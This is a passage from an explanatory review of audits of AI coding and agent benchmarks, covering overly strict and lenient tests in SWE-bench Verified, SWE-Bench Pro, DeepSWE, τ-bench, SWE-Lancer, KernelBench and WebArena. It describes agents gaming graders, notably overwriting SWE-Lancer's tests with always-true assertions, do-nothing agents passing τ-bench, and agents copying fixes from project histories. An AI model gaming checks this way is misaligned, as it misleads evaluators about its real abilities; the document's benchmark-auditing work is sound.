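Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method, called PROBE, in *Probe to Generate*. They altered gold patches with simple rules, such as changing "equal" to "not equal", and also had a language model write subtly wrong versions. In 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed the original tests. This figure counts tasks whose tests could miss an error, but agents may never make many of these errors. Some altered versions may also behave exactly like the gold patch, which would make the figure too high.

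PROBE then generated tests to catch the altered versions and ran them on patches from ten leading agents, whose scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The new tests rejected 329 patches, about 8.5% of those that had passed. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost with a newer model on the same patches, and it rejected 129. Only 14 patches were in both groups. Unless a large share of the rejections were mistaken, each method must have missed many errors that the other caught.

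Five agents appear in the main results of both *Probe to Generate* and *SWE-ABS*, with the same original scores. The UTBoost column shows the results of Li and colleagues' run.

| Agent | Original score | UTBoost | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
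| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

Three retests of TRAE's patches lowered its score by 3.2, 6.4 and 16.6 points. The rankings also differ between retests. TRAE stays ahead of live-SWE-agent under UTBoost and PROBE but falls behind it under SWE-ABS. Rovo Dev ranks last of the five agents in all three. The corrected scores cannot be taken as true success rates, but there is good evidence that the original scores counted a substantial number of wrong patches as correct.

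### The gold patch as the standard of correctness

All of these methods use the gold patch to decide what is correct. UTBoost and PatchDiff compare an agent's patch with it directly, while SWE-ABS and PROBE keep a new test only if the gold patch passes. If the gold patch contains a mistake, the new tests may require agents to repeat it. A more common problem is that the gold patch reflects choices that the issue left open.

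METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides a rough check on the gold patches. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 gold patches that the projects had merged. They would have accepted only 68% of the gold patches, which shows that another expert may not regard the developers' fix as the right one. The other 32% may still work, because maintainers can also object to code quality, and their decisions vary.

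Added tests are too strict when they require a choice that the gold patch merely happened to make. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The gold patch displayed the data safely and shortened it to 42 characters. SWE-ABS then generated a test that required the output to be no longer than 42 characters. The issue did not mention a limit, and the display function used in the gold patch has a default limit of 240, so the test would reject a valid fix that kept the default.

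Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found such requirements in 53 of them. They revised or removed those tests before calculating their main results. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of *tasks* with overly strict tests. *SWE-ABS* does not measure the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

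The results for those 53 tasks depend on how well the researchers repaired the tests. Excluding these tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683 (15.2% of all accepted patches) and the average score drop from 14.56 to 11.22 points. These lower figures are safer, but they still depend on whether the researchers noticed every overly strict test.

The paper's leading example shows why that is hard to guarantee. The task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches skip this step and fail a new test that supplies a number as the password. However, passwords are normally text, and the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention any other kind. A reviewer could reasonably consider the missing conversion a bug, or consider the conversion a precaution that nobody had asked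 for.

PROBE checks its tests more systematically. It rewrites the gold patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discards any test that the rewritten version fails. A language model also screens for tests that depend on the gold patch's implementation. Together these checks removed 23% of the proposed tests. But the rewritten versions keep any arbitrary choices in the gold patch's behaviour. A rewritten pytest fix would still shorten its output to 42 characters, so only the language model's screening could catch a test that required this.

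The studies also differ in how they treated doubtful cases. Wang, Pradel and Liu could not decide whether two-thirds of the patches they inspected were correct. Li and colleagues examined 66 rejected patches and found at most one ambiguous rejection. For *SWE-ABS*, two researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35), and had no category for patches that were correct or uncertain. PROBE and SWE-ABS both filter their tests, so they should produce fewer doubtful rejections than PatchDiff, but the way researchers set up their reviews may explain part of the difference. Even experienced programmers often disagree about whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

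If a patch has to pass every test, adding tests cannot increase the number of accepted patches, as Wu and colleagues note. Unfair tests would lower scores too, so a large drop does not show that the new tests are good. Good tests must also accept correct patches that differ from the gold patch.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures whether generated tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. Each task has a pool of both kinds, and a set of tests succeeds only if it judges every sampled patch correctly. The benchmark leaves out tasks that were consistently easy for test-writing systems. According to Wu and colleagues, the best main configuration wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch in 59.29% of tasks, but its tests also judged every other sampled patch correctly in only 9.21% of tasks.

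*SWEPatchTest* takes its labels from the source benchmarks' official tests, so some labels may be wrong. It excludes tasks whose official tests a language model judged to be weak or too closely tied to one implementation, which should make wrong labels less common but not eliminate them.

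## OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

In 2026 OpenAI twice had engineers look for benchmark tasks that reject correct patches. It first audited SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task set it had screened in 2024, and then SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. Tests alone cannot prove that a task rejects correct patches, because a rejected patch may be wrong, and someone has to compare it with a loosely worded issue to decide. Researchers can prove the opposite fault, accepting a wrong patch, by writing a test that the patch fails.

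### The February audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, with the best going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

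The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 138 (35.5%), what OpenAI called "narrow" tests enforced details of one implementation and so rejected many working solutions. In 26 (18.8%), what it called "wide" tests checked functionality that the issue did not mention. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had various other faults.

OpenAI doesn't say how often o3 had to fail a task for it to count as inconsistent, or how many of the six engineers had to agree on a fault. The agreement threshold matters because more reviewers can mean more flagged tasks, as in the 2024 campaign. The recheck should have removed some weak objections, but OpenAI did not report how many.

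### Two tasks that reject correct fixes

One of OpenAI's examples, `pylint-4551`, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are optional notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The user gave a short example with a text parameter and asked for the diagram to show the parameter's type.

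The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. An agent could make pyreverse display type hints correctly without creating a function with that name. The import would then raise an error when the harness loaded the test file, before any test ran, so the patch would fail every required test in the file.

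SWE-bench's creators and OpenAI's 2024 annotators had both screened for this kind of fault but missed this one. A fair version of the task would name the function in the issue or check only the diagram that pyreverse produces.

The other example, `sympy-18199`, concerns a function in the algebra system SymPy. Given three whole numbers, `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find values of $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $a$ is a multiple of $p$, then $x = 0$ always works, because both remainders are 0. In the issue, a user reports that the function leaves this answer out, and gives an example where $a$ is 17 × 17 and $p$ is 17.

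An agent can fix this by adding a check for the case where $p$ divides $a$. But the pull request behind the task resolved three issues. It also made the function work when $p$ is not prime, which is a different and larger job. SWE-bench took the task description from only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported error correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

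The SymPy tests check behaviour that the developers wanted, so they would be fair if the description included all three issues. The Pylint test would be unfair even to many people who understood the whole request, because it depends on the name one programmer chose for a function.

### How many of the 500 tasks are flawed

OpenAI audited only 27.6% of the benchmark and chose the tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of the 500 are flawed, which is 16.4%. If a share $u$ of those 362 tasks is also flawed, the overall rate is

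$$\frac{82 + 362u}{500}.$$

With $u$ = 5%, for example, the rate is 20%.

The 16.4% is a minimum only if the engineers judged the 82 tasks correctly. It is also a poor measure of how many tasks have weak tests. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that o3 failed, but tests that accept wrong patches make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with that fault were probably among the 362 that nobody reviewed. The retests in the previous section found many such tasks.

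Epoch AI had previously estimated a much lower error rate of 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark. Its original review called the rate relatively low and defined it as the share of tasks that are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. That definition is at least as broad as OpenAI's, so it cannot explain the lower figure. The figures more likely differ because OpenAI used 64 runs of o3 to find suspicious tasks and then had six engineers study each one. Epoch AI's page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

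Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, for example when a test needs network access. Agents had solved 11 of these 16 elsewhere at least once, so whether a task works can depend on where it is run.

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the two language models they had used as judges on the tasks OpenAI removed in 2024. They gave the models each task's issue and tests, but not the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged 117 tasks (23%) as having tests that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks with known labels, the two models together had caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Those labelled tasks were clear cases, so the models may be less accurate on the rest.

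Their standard for flagging a task is also lower than OpenAI's. They flag a task if its tests reject one reasonable fix, even when most developers would write a fix that passes. In one flagged task, Django crashed when a user entered a date with a very large year. The test requires the fixed code to return "0-0-0". The issue doesn't specify what to return, and a fix that returned the submitted values, as Django already did for other invalid dates, would fail.

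Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that 30 leading agents had written for flagged tasks. Each patch had failed the tests for the issue without breaking anything else. A language model loosened only the test requirements that the issue had not specified. The researchers kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the gold patch and the patches that had passed before all passed it. Under the new tests, 61% of the 2,186 patches passed.

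Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. To measure this, the researchers made the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a closely related case. Some of the 61% are probably wrong too. If all of them were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

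Their results make it likely that more than 16.4% of Verified tasks have overly strict tests, though part of the increase comes from their lower standard.

### How contamination hides flaws

If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. But OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points.

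One of them, `django-14725`, has tests that require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it was given was a development version of 4.1. It then implemented the parameter because hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes, which are likely to be included in any training data about programming. Removing copies of SWE-bench from the training data would not remove that knowledge.

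Memorization of this kind can hide flawed tasks from auditors. A task with an unfair test normally stands out because capable models keep failing it. A model that has memorized the missing detail passes, so an audit that selects tasks by their failures will skip the task. Some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not review may be flawed ones that o3 solved this way. Scores on such tasks also depend on how much of the project's history a model has memorized, not only on how well it programs.

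To find out how widespread contamination was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw task-specific information out of the other model. One language model rated how much of this information each response contained. Another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away.

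All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote out details of the issue and the exact text pattern that the fix added for checking usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a file name, a function and a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the central lines of a Django fix from a fragment of the issue's title.

OpenAI published a few examples but did not report what share of the tasks each model remembered. A model that can recall a fix in conversation did not necessarily rely on it during the benchmark. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 tasks by guessing well or by following conventions in the code, and the reviewers may have wrongly judged others to be almost impossible. The reasoning on `edit_only` is much better evidence because it shows the model using remembered information while it works.

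OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. When OpenAI questioned models about tasks from that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

### The July audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, led the development of SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, and the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. Each task gives agents a description of the problem, as in SWE-bench, and adds a list of requirements and a description of any new interfaces. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, a professional software engineer reviewed every task, clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable.

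The day after OpenAI made its new recommendation, an independent auditor who had used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen tasks advised against the switch, mainly because many tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task from the software project flipt, the tests wrongly expected the condition "is not one of" to be false for the number 3 and a list that does not contain 3. Another programmer later went through the whole public set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported getting no reply after raising this with the benchmark's maintainers. Neither audit had the staff or repeated reviews of OpenAI's audits, and the two auditors disagreed about whether lenient or strict tests were the bigger problem.

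OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026). By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

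In one review, AI agents based on OpenAI's coding tool Codex investigated each task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often resolves ambiguities in the instructions. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision on whether each task was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

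In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis, so that the analysis would not bias them. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI combined the two results to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Both reviews sorted the faults into four categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Effect on scores |
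|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of an implementation that the instructions never specify | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | The instructions omit something that the tests require and a solver could not reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass | Raises them |

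The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The Decoder also reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. OpenAI says more narrowly that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories the agents had assigned in 74% of cases, so the figure measures agreement about what was wrong with a task more than about whether anything was wrong. The engineers were harsher than the agents about whether a task was broken, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task. They also chose several categories for the same task more often than the agents did.

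The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks (about 69), while the agents and the researcher did so in 4.1% (about 30). Reviewers have trouble spotting weak tests, as they did in the 2024 campaign, and the engineers apparently found more of them.

Both percentages are based on the assumption that the 445 tasks that passed the filter are sound. OpenAI did not report having anyone review a sample of them to estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed. The filter was most likely to miss tasks with low-coverage tests, because models' attempts at those tasks look like successes. On the other hand, the reviewers knew that the filter had flagged every task they saw, which may have made them more inclined to find fault.

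Aggarwal and Hu ran their two judges on all 731 tasks without such a filter and flagged 258 (35%) for overly strict tests alone. They had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound, so they could not measure how often the judges wrongly flagged sound tasks on this benchmark.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because programmers on GitHub write issues and tests for each other.

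### How models passed broken tasks

OpenAI's figures show that a model can pass some of the tasks judged "broken". A model that scores 80.3% on 731 tasks fails about 144 of them. Excluding low-coverage cases, the agents and the researcher judged about 170 tasks to have a fault that rejects valid work, and the engineers judged about 180. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 of the 170, or at least 36 of the 180, and more if it also failed some sound tasks.

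A model may pass such a task by happening to make the same choices as the original developers, as with the tasks that OpenAI removed in 2024. It may also remember the fix or, as some agents did, read it in the project's history. Some of the labels may also be wrong. The 30% is best read as the share of tasks whose results cannot be trusted, and it does not mean that a perfect programmer would score 70%.

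### Datacurve's comparison and the audits of DeepSWE

A smaller study had already measured the errors in SWE-Bench Pro's grading directly. The company Datacurve published it in May 2026 together with DeepSWE, its own coding benchmark of 113 tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran 10 model configurations on them three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

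As VentureBeat words it, the tests rejected 24% of *correct* solutions and accepted 8.5% of *wrong* ones. On this reading, an agent that correctly solved 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%. The figures could instead be shares of all runs, in which case the tests and the judge gave different results on 32.5% of runs, and the average score was 15.5 points too low.

VentureBeat's wording suggests that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, which is hard to reconcile with later scores. If that rate applied to every model, even a perfect agent would score only 76%, yet one agent had reached 80.3% by July. Datacurve's small sample of tasks may partly explain the discrepancy. Runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail for the same reason, so 900 runs on 30 tasks provide much less information than 900 runs on different tasks. In the worst case, the margin of error on the 24%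 is about 15 percentage points either way. The judging model may also have accepted incorrect patches.

Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was promoting DeepSWE as the better benchmark, but its finding that SWE-Bench Pro's tests are more often too strict than too lenient agrees with OpenAI's audit. The comparison also helped DeepSWE's standing. In mid-June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, though The Decoder reported that it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

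In a later outside audit, *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran every DeepSWE reference solution through its own grader, which cost less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first because the test machine was missing a piece of software. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unstable or the software environment was out of date.

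Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, also found four reference solutions that did not receive full marks and three more whose results changed between runs. For the other 106 tasks, they tested whether the grader would accept incomplete work by removing one hunk (a block of neighbouring changes) at a time from the reference solution and grading what was left. In 36 tasks (34%), at least one of these shortened patches received full marks.

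This is compatible with Datacurve's 0.3%, which counts wrong solutions that agents wrote, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted tasks on which at least one shortened patch could pass. As with PROBE's altered patches, agents may never make some of these errors, and some of the shortened patches may still work. The researchers reported the results for removing hunks because many of the single lines they removed were comments or documentation. They still considered DeepSWE's graders the strongest of the official graders they examined, since they were handwritten to accept any working implementation.

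### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI responded with a revised benchmark in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. The team, most of them at Scale AI, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

The work went through several rounds. In the last full audit, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. A language model also studied failed runs from four agent set-ups and decided whether each run failed because of its model or the task. Together they flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking every flag and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. More than half of those 45 tasks had been flagged because their instructions supposedly gave away the solution. A final review changed 340 further tasks.

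The researchers counted each task once, under the fault that its main change addressed:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | 19.3% |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | 2.1% |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 4.7% |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | 3.0% |
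| Faulty grading set-up or container | 228 | 19 | 33.8% |
| Other | 15 | 6 | 2.9% |
| All | 391 | 89 | 65.7% |

The total of 66% is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but half of it comes from problems with the grading set-up or the container. Most of these tasks were repaired by changing the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection. A task that needed such a change could still have graded most patches correctly. The top three rows of the table, which are closest to OpenAI's four categories, add up to 190 tasks, or 26%. This is close to the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents and researcher found.

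One task, from the security scanner vuls, was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the instructions said to use the name of its folder, so agents reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the original developers had removed the ending, but the instructions didn't mention this. None of the agent set-ups that the researchers tried had solved the task. Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems that they tested solved it.

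Dan and colleagues never changed a test to suit the instructions. When an instruction needed correcting, they gave the new text to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, and released the task only if that engineer's solution passed. This is better evidence that a task is solvable than a passing gold patch, because the second engineer had only the information an agent gets. A different correct solution might still fail, though. This check also can't detect a test that accepts wrong work. The researchers did not write new tests for such tasks and discarded nearly all the ones they found, including a task from flipt in which a storage function that did nothing would have passed.

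On the 642 remaining tasks, 11 systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%, and the best, Claude Opus 5, failed only four. At least one system solved each task. Scores have risen since July partly because of the repairs, but also because these were mostly newer models and the 89 discarded tasks no longer count against them. The researchers blocked internet access and removed the fixes from the projects' histories so that agents could not look up the answers. But the fixes were public before these models were trained, so a model may still have remembered some of them.

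## The 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist and the ten benchmarks it assessed

The audits described so far all examined coding benchmarks. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues assessed a wider range, including benchmarks for web browsing, desktop computing, customer service and database queries. They used the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 requirements.

### How Zhu and colleagues built the checklist

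To find the benchmarks that AI developers use, the researchers went through the model announcements and technical reports that eight companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon) published between January 2024 and March 2025. They added benchmarks that had won academic awards, then narrowed the resulting 78 benchmarks to 17 agent benchmarks. They based the checklist on good practices in those 17, faults that other researchers had reported, related fields such as software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks.

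The full wording is in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, from Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It has three parts:

- *Task validity* has ten items. One requires developers to isolate the agent completely from the correct answers. Another requires a setup that does not change over time, which rules out live websites. A third requires a program that can solve every task automatically.
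- *Outcome validity* has 20 items, grouped by type of grader, so only some of them apply to any one benchmark. A grader that searches a reply for the right answer must not be fooled by an agent that lists every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, the developers must provide evidence that it is accurate and agrees with human judges.
- *Benchmark reporting* has 13 items, intended mainly for flaws that developers cannot remove. They should publish confidence intervals, for example, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

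Zhu and colleagues then assessed ten of the 17 benchmarks, all open source, which together covered the main abilities and grading methods. A benchmark's score for each part of the checklist is the percentage of applicable items it satisfied, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the three parts.

### The scores

The table shows the results that Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, published on the project's website.

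| Benchmark | What agents do | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning models for past competitions | 90 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Cybench | Solve security challenges | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| GAIA | Answer questions as a general assistant | 60 | 100 | 53.8 |
| τ-bench | Serve customers | 100 | 50 | 46.2 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 80 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
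| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | 80 | 50 | 53.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported software issues | 100 | 50 | 30.8 |
| BIRD | Write database queries | 60 | 50 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | Use websites | 40 | 50 | 46.2 |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics processors | 80 | 0 | 53.8 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting. A benchmark fell short in a category if it missed at least one item, whether that affected every task, one task or none. These figures therefore don't measure the share of broken tasks and can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

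Seven benchmarks had task-validity flaws, but the flaws varied a lot in seriousness. MLE-bench is included only because its prompt does not state the versions of tools such as Python, while WebArena missed six of the ten task-validity items. Five benchmarks had flaws of both types, and only Cybench had neither.

The reporting gaps were more uniform. Nine of the ten benchmarks did not report statistical uncertainty, and nine did not report the score of a trivial agent. Testing a trivial agent takes little effort and would have revealed the best-known fault in the audit.

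For five benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found new faults and measured their effect. (For SWE-bench Verified they relied on UTBoost's retests.)

| Benchmark | Requirement violated | Effect on scores | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Answers are hard to guess (O.b.3) and end states are hard to match by trivial means (O.g.3) | Raises them | 38% |
| τ-bench | The grader resists agents that list every answer (O.b.2) | Raises them | 40% |
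| SWE-Lancer | The agent cannot reach the ground truth (T.5) | Raises them | Up to 100% |
| KernelBench | Test inputs cover edge cases (O.e.1) and all relevant variations (O.e.2) | Raises them | 31% |
| WebArena | The grader resists agents that list every answer (O.b.2), and developers have checked the judging model (O.c.1) | Raises them | 1.4–5.2% |
| OSWorld | The setup does not change over time (T.6) | Lowers them | 28% |

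Some percentages in the last column are scores of agents designed to exploit the fault, while others are based on ordinary agents' work.

### τ-bench

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database while following a company's rules. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. On some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for required text.

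An agent can pass 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks by doing nothing, because the user's request is forbidden and the grader only checks that the database is unchanged. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required text appears word for word in the database. An agent that prints the whole database passes those too, for a total of 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks.

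Zhu and colleagues report that the do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, beating a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. The leaderboard in the original *τ-bench* repository lists a GPT-4o agent at 42%. But τ-bench also measures reliability by counting only the tasks that an agent passes in all of several trials. By that measure, GPT-4o's score falls to 27.3% over two trials and 20% over four. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it still scores 38%, nearly twice GPT-4o's score over four trials.

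τ-bench can inflate an agent's score on the airline tasks by at most 38 percentage points, and it inflates an ordinary agent's score by less. The inflation comes only from agents that pass without checking the rules or changing anything. An agent that looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable and refuses has earned its pass, while one that wrongly grants the refund changes the database and fails.

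OSWorld handles such cases better. About 8% of its tasks are deliberately impossible, and according to Epoch AI, a model is supposed to state that they are infeasible. An agent that says nothing doesn't pass these tasks, although one that called every task infeasible would presumably pass them all.

The project's code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, includes a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring 38%. Later repairs by others mostly addressed faults in the tasks and answer keys. *SABER* (2025), a paper on preventing agents from making harmful changes, found that annotation errors and underspecified tasks lowered scores, and released a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified.

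Princeton HAL now warns on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel flights against the rules, so an agent that follows the rules fails. Some tasks involve dates that have already passed, so the requested action is impossible. Princeton HAL uses only the other 26 tasks for its main results, and its top-ranked agent scores 83.1% on them.

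Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, has released two successors to the benchmark. The second, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes based on *SABER*'s analysis. According to Sierra's *τ-Bench* page, the company removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviours. That summary does not mention agents that pass by doing nothing.

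### SWE-Lancer and KernelBench

SWE-Lancer grades programming jobs with end-to-end tests, which imitate a person using the finished software. The tests were in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could access. The password kept the agent from reading the files, but not from listing their names or overwriting them. An agent could therefore replace every test with a statement that is always true, such as `assert 1 == 1`, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

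The experiment proves that the benchmark was completely exploitable, but it provides no evidence that any published SWE-Lancer scores came from this trick. UIUC Kang Lab suggests putting the archive inside a second password-protected archive, which would hide the names of the test files. SWE-bench avoids the problem more simply, because its harness adds the test files only after the agent has finished.

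In KernelBench, the agent receives an operation written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and writes a faster version as a kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor. The grader fuzz-tests the kernel by running it and the original on random inputs and comparing the results. But it varies only the numbers in the input, never the input's shape (how many rows and columns it has) or its layout in memory.

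One kernel that KernelBench accepted splits a sum across many threads, then combines their partial sums. If there are more threads than data items, the kernel can read uninitialized memory. The grader's tests included no input small enough to cause this.

Random numbers can also be a poor test of particular operations. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and then takes the average. The average depends only on the length of the list, so a kernel could return the right answer every time without using the numbers. Another task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If the random numbers are all below 2, every result is 0.

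To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated kernels for each of the benchmark's level-1 tasks. They had the model o3-mini look for flaws and write a test for each one. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on a large collection of kernels published by the company Sakana AI. The paper reports that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%. In the conference talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025) instead says that 31% of the kernels KernelBench had graded as correct were wrong.

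These are the same only if KernelBench accepted every kernel in the collection. If it accepted 60%, for example, and 31% of those were wrong, about 41% of the collection would be correct, a difference of 19 points. In either case, the figure describes one company's kernels. It also depends on whether a kernel should have to work for shapes other than the one in the task. A programmer might reasonably write a fast kernel for that shape alone, and the paper does not separate kernels that fail only on other shapes from those that fail on the original.

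### WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on self-contained copies of websites. In some tasks the agent must change something on a site, and in others it must answer a question. For many of the questions, the grader accepts any reply that contains the expected text, so an agent can include a lot of irrelevant text and still pass. In other cases a language model judges the answer.

One question was how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The expected answer was 63 minutes, but the judging model accepted the agent's reply that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, a total of 53. The judging model also accepted empty replies on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A", so an agent that did nothing passed them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults together raise scores by 1.4–5.2%.

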